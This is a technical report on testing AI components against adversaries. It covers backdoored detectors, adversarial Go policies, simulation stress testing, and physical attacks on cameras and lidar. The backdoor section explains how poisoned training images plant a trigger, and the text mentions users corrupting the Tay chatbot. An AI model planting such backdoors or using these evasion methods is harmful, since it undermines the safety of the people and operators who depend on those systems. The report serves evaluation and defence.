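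A clean record is good evidence against an attack that degrades ordinary performance. If somebody had spoiled the detector's training data so badly that it struggled with ordinary vehicles, 3,000 passes would almost certainly have shown it, but a more careful attacker would leave ordinary performance intact.

Extraction does not damage the trial record, but it can help an attacker evade the detector, because the attacker can test nets on a good copy. Attackers without a copy can also find ways to evade it if they can submit images and see the detector's outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an image that fools a classifier. Someone who has bought or captured a drone can send it these queries, although the truck crew cannot.

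Poisoning is harder to arrange, because the attacker has to reach the training process. Most of the real cases that NIST describes involve systems that kept learning after release. In 2016, Microsoft took its Tay chatbot offline within a day, after users taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. If the drone's makers retrain the detector on images from operations, the truck crews will be supplying some of the training data, and the component in use will no longer be the one that passed the trials.

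### Why nobody can test every trigger

A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2017, Gu and colleagues planted one in an image classifier by adding a small patch to some of the training images and changing their labels. The trained classifier worked normally except on images with the patch, for which it gave the answer they had chosen. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. For the drone, the trigger could be a checkered sticker on the roof of a truck. The attacker would slip some pictures of stickered trucks into the training data with no boxes drawn around them, and the detector would learn to ignore any truck with that sticker.

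If something like the sticker turns up by accident in one pass in a million, there is a 0.3 per cent chance that at least one of the 3,000 trials includes it. Testers could also try stickers on purpose, but an eight-by-eight grid of black or white squares has about 18 billion billion possible patterns. Testing them all at 3,000 trials a day would take about 17 trillion years, and the trigger might not be a sticker at all but another object, such as a hat. The National Academies call it "intractable to test against all possible triggers".

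The task is somewhat easier than this count implies, because a backdoored detector may also respond to patterns that resemble the trigger, and testers can examine the inside of the model as well as its answers. Some tools work backwards from a trained model to the pattern most likely to cause errors, and others look for unusual groups of images in the training data. NIST warns that most of these tools were designed for one type of image classifier and for triggers with a fixed pattern, so they may fail against subtler triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, showed that a defender cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. For example, a detector that has learned to ignore trucks with a certain sticker looks much like one that has learned to ignore trucks on billboards.

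The National Academies therefore recommend making backdoors hard to plant, mainly by guarding the data. They also suggest running a monitor during operation to detect attacks that lower the component's overall performance. Testers can plant a backdoor of their own to check that the monitor detects it. This seems sensible, but a single missed truck lowers overall performance very little, and the monitor would need another source of information to detect that the truck was there.

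### Go programs as an experiment

In the drone example, an opponent's effect is hard to separate from those of light, distance and unfamiliar trucks. The board game Go has none of these complications. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and capture stones by surrounding them. An attacker can make only moves that any player could make, so every attack stays within the conditions the program was designed for.

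KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). It learned the game mainly by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the most promising moves. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, which amounts to a long field test against strong players who wanted to win. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had previously exploited the weaknesses they found.

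Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. They could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. Their first adversary won by leading KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in force. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and its training took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

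The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got an entirely different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
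| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million (unpatched) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million (unpatched) | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helped against the adversary, but not nearly enough to make KataGo safe. The adversary is a poor Go player that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. A program's ranking against ordinary players is therefore a bad guide to how it will do against this opponent.

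Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

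KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 a new version, using a small amount of search, won all 50 of its games against the old adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three kinds of defence, starting with later versions of KataGo that had received more than twice as much of the special training. A retrained adversary won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against the version from December 2023, and 27 per cent at 65,536 visits according to *Beyond the Board*, a plainer account of the same research. Another adversary used a new attack that did not involve rings. It got KataGo to give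 away two stones for no reason, which brought one of the adversary's dead groups back to life, and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training. A further ring attack then won 56 per cent of games against the version from May 2024, at 65,536 visits.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The last adversary, trained after that version was finished, beat it in 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defended program, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

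The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small patches of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of the best humans, but a retrained adversary won 78 per cent of games against it at 65,536 visits.

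All of these defences worked well against existing attacks, which Tseng and colleagues found took little computing to defend against. But the defences had trouble with adversaries that trained after the defence was in place. They did increase the computing needed for an attack, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make a successful attack infeasible. Finding attacks to train on is the slow part. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries used 18 times as much computing as the defenders.

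*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a network that mixes the two designs. On 24 of the original adversary's games, it cut the measured chance of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. That is a real improvement against a known attack, but Ju, Wu and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. Every defence failed that test in the experiments of Tseng and colleagues.

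Two events in the summer of 2026 give a rough idea of how much weaker Go programs are against an adversary than in ordinary play. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months and had a two-stone head start. Afterwards he said he could not be confident of beating it consistently even with that advantage. A month later Ke Jie, a former champion who had lost to the program AlphaGo, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by playing like an idiot, even after giving them nine stones. The Chinese news report of his remarks, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), includes no game records, but the remarks fit what Pelrine did. The programs and settings differ, so the two handicaps can't be compared directly. Still, people using the trick can give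 a program a head start and win, even though the world's best player needs one himself in ordinary play.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They also had a great advantage over the truck crew because they could play against a copy of their target as often as they liked. But Pelrine needed only the records of their games to learn the attack. Similarly, if somebody with a captured drone and a large computer works out which netting defeats the detector, the crews only have to buy it, which is how the share of encounters with netting could rise from 1 per cent to 40.

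### Some borderline cases

In San Francisco in the summer of 2023, protesters disabled driverless cars from Cruise and Waymo by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stopped until somebody removed the cone. The protesters changed the cars' surroundings to stop them working, so the situation was adversarial, although it required no knowledge of machine learning. Whether the cars failed depends on the claim being tested. It is reasonable for a car to stop when there is an object on its bonnet, and a safety case that counts only collisions would record no loss. If the claim is that the cars provide a reliable taxi service, every cone is a successful attack on availability. A cone blown onto a car by the wind would have had the same effect, but it would count as a rare condition, and nobody would expect the same thing to happen to the next car.

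Smoke and fog can look almost the same on camera. The National Academies use the term "AI corruption" for both intentional and unintentional interference, including deliberate attacks and bad weather. This grouping is useful to an engineer studying how a detector performs when its view is obscured. If smoke and fog blur the picture in the same way, flights in fog can provide an estimate of s for smoke. They can't provide q, because a crew with smoke canisters can light one whenever it hears a drone. Smoke from a farmer's burning stubble also results from a human choice, but it counts as an ordinary or rare condition because the farmer isn't trying to hide anything from the drone.

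The weapons scanner sold by the US company Evolv is harder to classify. People walk through it on their way into schools and stadiums, and its software is supposed to detect weapons while ignoring keys and phones. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Evolv of making deceptive claims about how well it worked. According to the FTC's complaint, the scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. Staff then made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 per cent.

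The complaint concerned what Evolv had told its customers, and these facts do not show that the person with the knife knew how the scanner worked or had disguised the weapon. Under the definition used for the truck crew, walking in with a knife is not in itself an attack on the AI component, though choosing that knife because scanners tend to miss it would be. But a weapons scanner is meant to catch people who do not want to be caught, so a test in which volunteers carry knives in their pockets is nominal only in the sense that nobody is looking for the scanner's weak points. Anyone who has read about the stabbing has a hint about where to find those weak points.

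The FTC's settlement with Evolv barred the company from making unsupported claims about the scanner's performance and let some schools cancel their contracts. It did not require the scanner to reach a particular detection rate, whether or not someone was trying to evade it.

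## Searching for failures in simulation

The drone team flew 3,000 passes without a miss. In a simulator, a program can search for misses by choosing the conditions of each new run according to how close earlier runs came to failing. Most situations in ordinary use are easy, so random trials mostly test cases that the system handles well. A search concentrates on the hard cases, so it finds failures much faster, but its results are harder to interpret.

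### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The method doesn't need access to the tested system's inner workings, so engineers could also use it on the drone's detector.

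The search starts with a simulator that models the system and its surroundings and advances in short time steps. For the drone, each step would produce a new camera image of the road and truck for the detector to process.

In adaptive stress testing, a search program picks what happens next in the surroundings, which chance would normally decide. It might have a gust tilt the drone, a cloud cover the sun, or the truck turn. These events are called disturbances, and a model of ordinary conditions gives each one a probability.

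At each step, the program receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so less likely disturbances give lower rewards. If the run ends in a failure, the program also gets a fixed bonus. Otherwise, it gets a penalty that grows with the distance from failure. For aircraft, that distance is the smallest separation between them during the run. For the detector, it could be the amount by which the confidence score exceeded the threshold.

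Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely of the failing runs gets the highest total. Suppose the detector misses a truck after a gust (probability 0.1), a shadow (0.1) and a branch across the view (0.2). The combined probability is 0.002, whose logarithm is −6.2. In another run, the detector misses the truck because the driver suddenly reverses into a hedge, an event with a probability of 0.00001, whose logarithm is −11.5. Both runs earn the bonus, but the first has the higher score.

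Over thousands of runs, a learning algorithm finds which choices lead to high scores. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which records the choices tried so far as a tree and returns to the promising branches, with a bonus for branches it has seldom tried. At the end it outputs the best-scoring run as a list of random seeds, which engineers can use to replay the failure exactly.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the encounters, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. In one of the near collisions, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to react to an instruction. Searches with three aircraft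 found cases where ACAS X gave all three the same climb rate, which did nothing to separate them. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The 18 per cent is not an accident rate, because Lee and colleagues started the encounters from positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then steered them towards a near collision. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000. The other 82 encounters are also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed a near collision or there may have been none to find.

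*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to cars. It reports that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, found likelier failures than tree search and did so more efficiently. Lee and colleagues also developed a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur in only one of them. After retraining the detector, the drone's makers could use this side-by-side search to look for trucks that the old detector would have marked and the new one misses.

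### Any failure at all

Falsification is a search for any violation of a requirement, however improbable. In simulated traffic, it can find failures of little use to an engineer, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane too late for anyone to avoid it. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScenicProver*, a paper on combining tests and proofs into assurance cases, that falsification finds counterexamples but gives no guarantee about how probable failures are.

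A tester who instead draws simulated situations at random from the operational profile can estimate a failure rate with the same formulas as in a field test, but needs just as many trials.

Testers run into problems when they search for failures and then report the result as a rate. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that give failure rates without statistical evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes, and studies that count similar failures separately. For example, 500 misses under the same tree are probably the result of one weakness.

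### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for this in the arithmetic. Let p(x) be the natural probability of a situation x, and q(x) its probability in the simulated runs. Each failure then counts with the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimated natural failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the number of runs.

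Take the farmers' netted hay trucks, which have a natural probability of 0.0001. The team sets its simulator to put netting on 10 per cent of trucks and does 1,000 runs. About 100 of them have a netted truck, and the detector misses 20 of these and nothing else. Each miss has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, so the estimated natural failure rate is

20 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00002

or one miss in 50,000 passes. With natural sampling, the team would have needed about a million runs to expect 20 such misses.

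The other 900 runs each have a weight of 0.9999 / 0.9, or about 1.1. If the detector had missed a truck in one of them, the estimate would have risen to about 0.0011, more than 50 times as high. The 1,000 runs therefore give a fairly good estimate of misses caused by netting, but a poor one of rare misses with other causes. The method saves the most work when testers already know roughly where the failures are.

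The estimate is right on average only if every naturally occurring situation in which the system can fail has some chance of appearing in the simulated runs. If the team's simulator has no fog, the estimate will leave out misses in fog, whatever weights the team uses.

### Ordinary traffic with a few dangerous moves

A motorway is harder to handle than a single net, because dozens of drivers make a new decision every second. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all the decisions the testers altered. If they alter many, a few runs get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unstable.

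Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, tested a car in simulated traffic by altering less than 2 per cent of the manoeuvres near it. They first built ordinary traffic from recordings of drivers around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Each simulated driver has 33 options at every step: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. The program multiplies the natural probability of each option by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test, then adds up the results for each vehicle. It makes dangerous options more likely for the vehicle with the highest total, while the others drive normally.

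The program must estimate the chance of a crash without knowing how the tested car makes decisions, so it uses a simple driving model as a stand-in. A poor stand-in slows the search, but the weights still correct the result. One of the two simulated cars crashed in about one of every 22 tests, each 400 metres long. After weighting, this rate agreed with the car's crash rate in ordinary simulated traffic, about one in 1.5 million miles.

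In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a neural network that learned when to make a dangerous move. Because most driving is uneventful, they trained it only on the critical moments, which in one training experiment meant discarding 99.3 per cent of the time steps. They also tested a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving program, on two test tracks. The car drove on an empty track while its software received the positions of virtual vehicles.

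The two studies measured how many tests it took to bring the margin of error down to 30 per cent of the estimated crash rate:

| Experiment | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in mixed traffic | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated motorway, first car (2021) | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| Simulated motorway, second car (2021) | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| Simulated motorway (2023) | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
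| Simulated German roundabout (2023) | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, motorway track (2023) | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track (2023) | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Speed-ups like these let researchers estimate crash rates that would take hundreds of millions of miles to measure on the road. In simulation, Feng and colleagues could check the weighted results against hundreds of millions of ordinary runs. They could not do the same on the tracks, where nobody could drive 25 million tests, so the two largest figures are less well supported.

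### Autoware in 2025 and 2026

The Michigan group has since applied the method to whole trips through a simulated town. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, explain how they get simulated people to crash realistically. Every driver has a small probability of overlooking a neighbouring vehicle for a while. The researchers adjust the probabilities of different errors, run the simulation, compare the mix of crashes with police statistics and adjust again.

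*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real Michigan data. This close agreement is reassuring but unsurprising after so much tuning. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

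In an earlier test with the same simulator, reported in *TeraSim* (2025), Autoware crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, or 2,000 times the human rate. The 2025 comparison used a lower human crash rate than the 2026 one, which accounts for part of the apparent doubling in Autoware's relative performance. With the 2026 human rate, the earlier ratio would have been about 1,400.

The search also uncovered faults that the researchers were not looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, Autoware planned a new path around it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in certain relative positions, so a fixed set of test scenarios could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

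In a separate set of 14 tests of basic skills, Autoware passed six. It hit the pedestrian in 79 per cent of the runs in which one crossed outside a crosswalk. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases and did not weight them, so this figure shows a weakness but does not measure how often Autoware would hit pedestrians in a real town.

### An opponent has no natural probability

The weight of 0.001 in the netting example was based on farmers' habits. If truck crews start hiding from the drone and put nets on 40 per cent of their trucks, and those nets defeat the detector as often as the farmers' did, the detector will miss 8 per cent of trucks, which is 4,000 times the estimated rate. The estimate of 0.00002 remains correct for conditions in which people use nets to hold down hay.

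The team could replace 0.0001 with 0.4 and recalculate, but the crews control that figure, and their nets may work more often than the farmers' 20 per cent. A pattern that no farmer uses has a natural probability of zero and therefore a weight of zero, so the detector could miss every truck under it without changing the estimate.

The word "adversarial" in the name of the Michigan method can mislead. The simulated drivers make moves that look hostile, but the weights scale each move down to the rate at which ordinary drivers make it by mistake. The estimated crash rate therefore applies to natural traffic, which doesn't include drivers who want to cause a crash with a robotaxi.

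Adaptive stress testing has a similar limitation because it rewards likely events. Some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found involved a pilot who suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft just as the two were about to pass. They considered this extremely unlikely, and noted that making ACAS X intervene earlier would produce more unnecessary alerts. Accepting that risk to avoid extra alerts is sensible for civil aviation, but a hostile pilot might choose this manoeuvre deliberately.

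To find what an opponent could do, a tester has to set aside how often situations occur naturally and search within the limits of a threat model. In *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a test platform that combines real and virtual traffic, the surrounding cars become more aggressive when the tested car copes well. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) describes a compromise in which the search looks for dangerous traffic but is penalised for straying too far from normal driving. For the drone, it would make more sense to penalise the use of money and time, since the crew have one afternoon and a few hundred euros. Such a search could find the disguise that works with the least money and time, but it would not produce a failure rate.

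Tools for finding failures in simulation come mostly from civilian industries. Sofia and colleagues want researchers to validate these tools under genuinely adversarial conditions. The first stage of their plan, which covers 2026 and 2027, includes adversarial testing.

### Errors in the simulator

A search can find faults in the simulator as easily as faults in the system. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that robots trained in simulation sometimes do well only because they exploit errors in the model. A search program rewarded for finding failures can exploit such errors too. If the team's simulator draws wet roads as perfect mirrors, the search may return hundreds of misses that would never happen on real wet roads.

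Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call such results false alarms. They waste engineers' time, but a real trial can expose them. The opposite error, false confidence, occurs when a simulator is easier than reality and misses some real failures. This is more dangerous because engineers see no failure to investigate. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which only 61 measured the gap between simulation and reality in more than one way, for example in both the sensor data and the car's behavior.

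The Autoware results leave out an important source of failure, errors in detecting other vehicles, because Liu and colleagues gave the software every vehicle's true position. The estimate of one crash every 330 miles therefore applies to a car that always knows where the other vehicles are. A car that had to find them with its own sensors would presumably do worse. A drone test designed the same way would give the drone the truck's position, so it would not test the detector. The Michigan simulations in 2021 and 2023 also concentrated on road layout and moving vehicles. Feng and colleagues say that testers could add weather, but would need a lot of data on it.

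Simulators for small drones often assume that a motor responds instantly, whereas *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) gives a typical lag of about 0.15 seconds. The effects of such simplifications can be hard to trace. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), drones that could fly through a series of narrow gaps in simulation sometimes failed at the second or third gap in reality, even though the real and simulated flights still looked much the same after the first.

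*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares the failures of a small self-driving car with those of a detailed virtual copy, using both accidental disturbances and inputs designed to fool the software. It reports serious gaps between virtual and physical results even when the copy was faithful, which casts doubt on test methods that use only virtual cars. The 2026 track tests are more encouraging, since the real Lincoln had a similar variety of crashes to the simulated one. However, the other vehicles were still virtual and the Lincoln received their true positions, so the trial mainly checked the simulation of the car's own movements.

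The drone team could check its 20 simulated misses by putting netting on a real truck and flying the same passes. If the detector marks the truck in 15 of them, most of the simulated misses were probably false alarms. These flights could not rule out false confidence, because the team would be testing only nets and angles that had already fooled the detector in the simulator. To find a disguise that the simulator cannot represent, someone has to build one and test it with a real camera.

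## Physical attacks on cameras and other sensors

Researchers usually design a disguise to fool a detector by changing the pixels of a digital image until a model gets it wrong. They then print the image and test whether it still works in front of a camera. Many attacks that succeed on a screen fail outdoors, and some that fool a camera outdoors have no effect on the vehicle carrying it.

### From pixels to printed patterns

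In the simplest digital attack, the attacker can change every pixel of an image x by a small amount. The model is f, the correct answer is y, and the loss L is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. The attacker looks for the set of changes δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

This is the worst-case loss from the table of formulas for the drone, with only faint changes permitted. In a common benchmark, ε is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, and then change the pixels accordingly in many small steps.

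A truck crew cannot edit the drone's pictures. It can only change the truck, without knowing the angle or the light in which the drone will see it. Researchers allow for this with a method called expectation over transformation, in which the program looks for a pattern p that works well on average:

maximise the average of L(f(t(p)), y) over many conditions t

Here t(p) is a picture of the patterned object under one set of conditions, such as a particular distance, angle and brightness.

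Test conditions strongly affect the result. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, noticed that earlier attacks on stop signs gave every size of sign in the picture the same weight. A moving car's camera records a sign at small sizes in more frames than at large ones, because the sign's size in the picture is proportional to 1/D, where D is its distance. At constant speed, the camera records as many frames between 40 and 35 metres as between 10 and 5 metres, but the sign grows by only 14 per cent over the first stretch and doubles over the second. The share of frames in which the sign has size s therefore falls as 1/s².

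Once the pattern is on a real object, researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. A case may be a single video frame, a whole approach to a sign, or a combination of a car and a pattern, and the same sticker can have very different success rates depending on which of these is counted.

### Stickers on stop signs

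In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues made an object detector miss a real stop sign by putting printed stickers on it. They reported a success rate of 63.5 per cent outdoors from up to 30 feet away, and Wang, Luo and colleagues got 61.0 per cent when they repeated the attack. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system on the road. The paper calls this the first successful attack of its kind on a commercial classifier.

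These rates describe what a detector recognised, so Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether a car would drive past the sign without stopping. They put full-size printed signs beside a road and filmed them along the direction of travel, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. They measured how often four detectors missed the sign on each of nine stretches of that distance, and fed those miss rates into a simulated car with its own tracking, planning and control software. None of the attacks made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour. The most effective attack, Eykholt's stickers, had an average success rate of 71.2 per cent against the YOLO v2 detector.

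The detailed results for that attack explain much of the difference:

| Distance | Plain sign missed | Sign with stickers missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4–5 m | 0% | 42% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10% |
| 10–15 m | 29% | 24% |
| 15–20 m | 69% | 65% |
| 20–45 m (five stretches) | 100% | 100% |

The 71.2 per cent is the average of all nine stretches. On the five farthest, the detector missed the sign every time, with or without stickers. On the four nearest, it missed the sign in an average of 35 per cent of frames with stickers and 24 per cent without. Most of the 71.2 per cent is therefore due to the detector's short range.

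An attack also has to work at the right moment. At 30 miles an hour, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop, so the attacker had to hide the sign from the detector before the car got that close. Under one attack, a newer detector still detected the sign in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. This was more than enough for the tracker, the software that links detections across frames and keeps an object on record through short gaps.

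Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks, weighting the stop sign's apparent sizes as a moving camera would see them and focusing on the distances before the braking point. The share of runs in which the car failed to stop at the sign rose by about 70 percentage points on average. In one case, the attack's success rate averaged across distance ranges rose only from 41 to 62 per cent, but at 35 miles an hour the car went from stopping in all ten runs to stopping in none.

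The original attacks also sometimes caused failures. When the simulated car braked more gently, one of them made it run the stop sign in 20 or 50 per cent of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. A T-shirt pattern from earlier research, designed to hide pedestrians, led to collisions in about 47 per cent of simulated runs without any redesign. The simulation may also have made the car look safer than it was, because it generated misses at random and independently for each frame. Real misses often occur in consecutive frames, which makes a tracker more likely to lose an object.

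*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites this finding as a main reason for testing attacks on real hardware running all of the vehicle's software.

### Four production cars

Makers of commercial cars do not publish their sign-recognition models, so an outside attacker has to develop a pattern on a substitute model, an approach called a transfer attack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on four recent car models from popular brands. The tests used three published methods for hiding signs, each with two public substitute models, on stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour speed limit signs. Not every car recognises both signs, which left 30 combinations to test.

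Two of the 30 worked, or 6.7 per cent. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent for transfer between research models. Their reported rates also predicted poorly which method would work. The method with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, while Eykholt's, with 18.9 per cent, hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs.

That car recognised the plain stop sign in all three ordinary runs, and the other cars did equally well. A road test without altered signs would not have revealed the difference between them. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary tests can miss a real weakness, and also that laboratory attacks mostly failed on real products.

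Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that memory was part of the reason for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign on record. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. If an attack has probability x of working at each of m separate moments, then

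probability of hiding a sign = xᵐ

probability of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these come to 3 per cent and 97 per cent. When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this reasoning to measurements of white-box attacks, the success rate of Eykholt's stickers fell from 57 to 7 per cent. Another hiding method fell from 87 to 45 per cent, while the corresponding method for creating false signs reached 88 per cent.

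But memory alone cannot explain the road results. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that missed the altered signs had it. Wang, Xie and colleagues could not examine the software and did not establish the other causes.

Their test may make the cars look safer than they are. An attack that fails three times out of three could still work up to 63 per cent of the time, by the same 95 per cent calculation as for the drone's clean record. For safety, the researchers drove at only 5 miles an hour, so a car took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 25 miles an hour, it would have had under five seconds to detect the sign. They also recorded what the dashboard displayed, which doesn't show whether a car or its driver would have stopped.

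The same arithmetic applies to the truck crew's netting. Suppose it hides the truck in 90 per cent of frames, a pass lasts 30 frames, and the drone marks the truck if the detector finds it in any of them. If the frames are independent, the netting hides the truck throughout only 4 per cent of passes. If the netting either works for the whole pass or not at all, it hides the truck throughout 90 per cent of them. Testers can therefore infer little from a per-frame success rate about s, the share of encounters in which the netting works, unless they also know how the detector's misses cluster.

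### Lidar at 60 kilometres an hour

Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker can fire laser pulses at the sensor to remove real objects from its data or add false ones. Until recently, researchers had done this only from within 15 metres, and against vehicles that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 kilometres an hour.

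For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that tracks a moving lidar from up to 110 metres away. On a private road, they drove a car towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane, making four runs at each of six speeds. At 60 kilometres an hour, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as the braking distance without reaction time. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian 76 to 100 per cent of the time over the same distances, and every time between 20 and 40 metres.

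A second lidar used pulse fingerprinting, which manufacturers introduced so that a lidar could recognise its own pulses and avoid interference from others nearby. The researchers developed a new version of the attack for it. At 60 kilometres an hour, this version succeeded every time beyond 40 metres but only 50 per cent of the time between 20 and 30 metres. That 50 per cent is hard to attribute to the attack, because the detector missed the pedestrian 51 per cent of the time at that distance without it.

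Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, the driving program from the Michigan tests. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car. It was travelling at 5 kilometres an hour and used a third, older lidar. In another test, a false wall stopped the vehicle for as long as the attack lasted. There is good evidence that the attack works at high speed and that it can cause a crash, but this evidence comes from separate experiments.

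A car with several sensors may still detect what its lidar misses. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, explains that hiding an object from the lidar can lead to a collision only if the software relies mainly on the lidar when it combines sensor data, and the attack continues with few interruptions while the car is close. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that robotaxis like Waymo's may have their own countermeasures.

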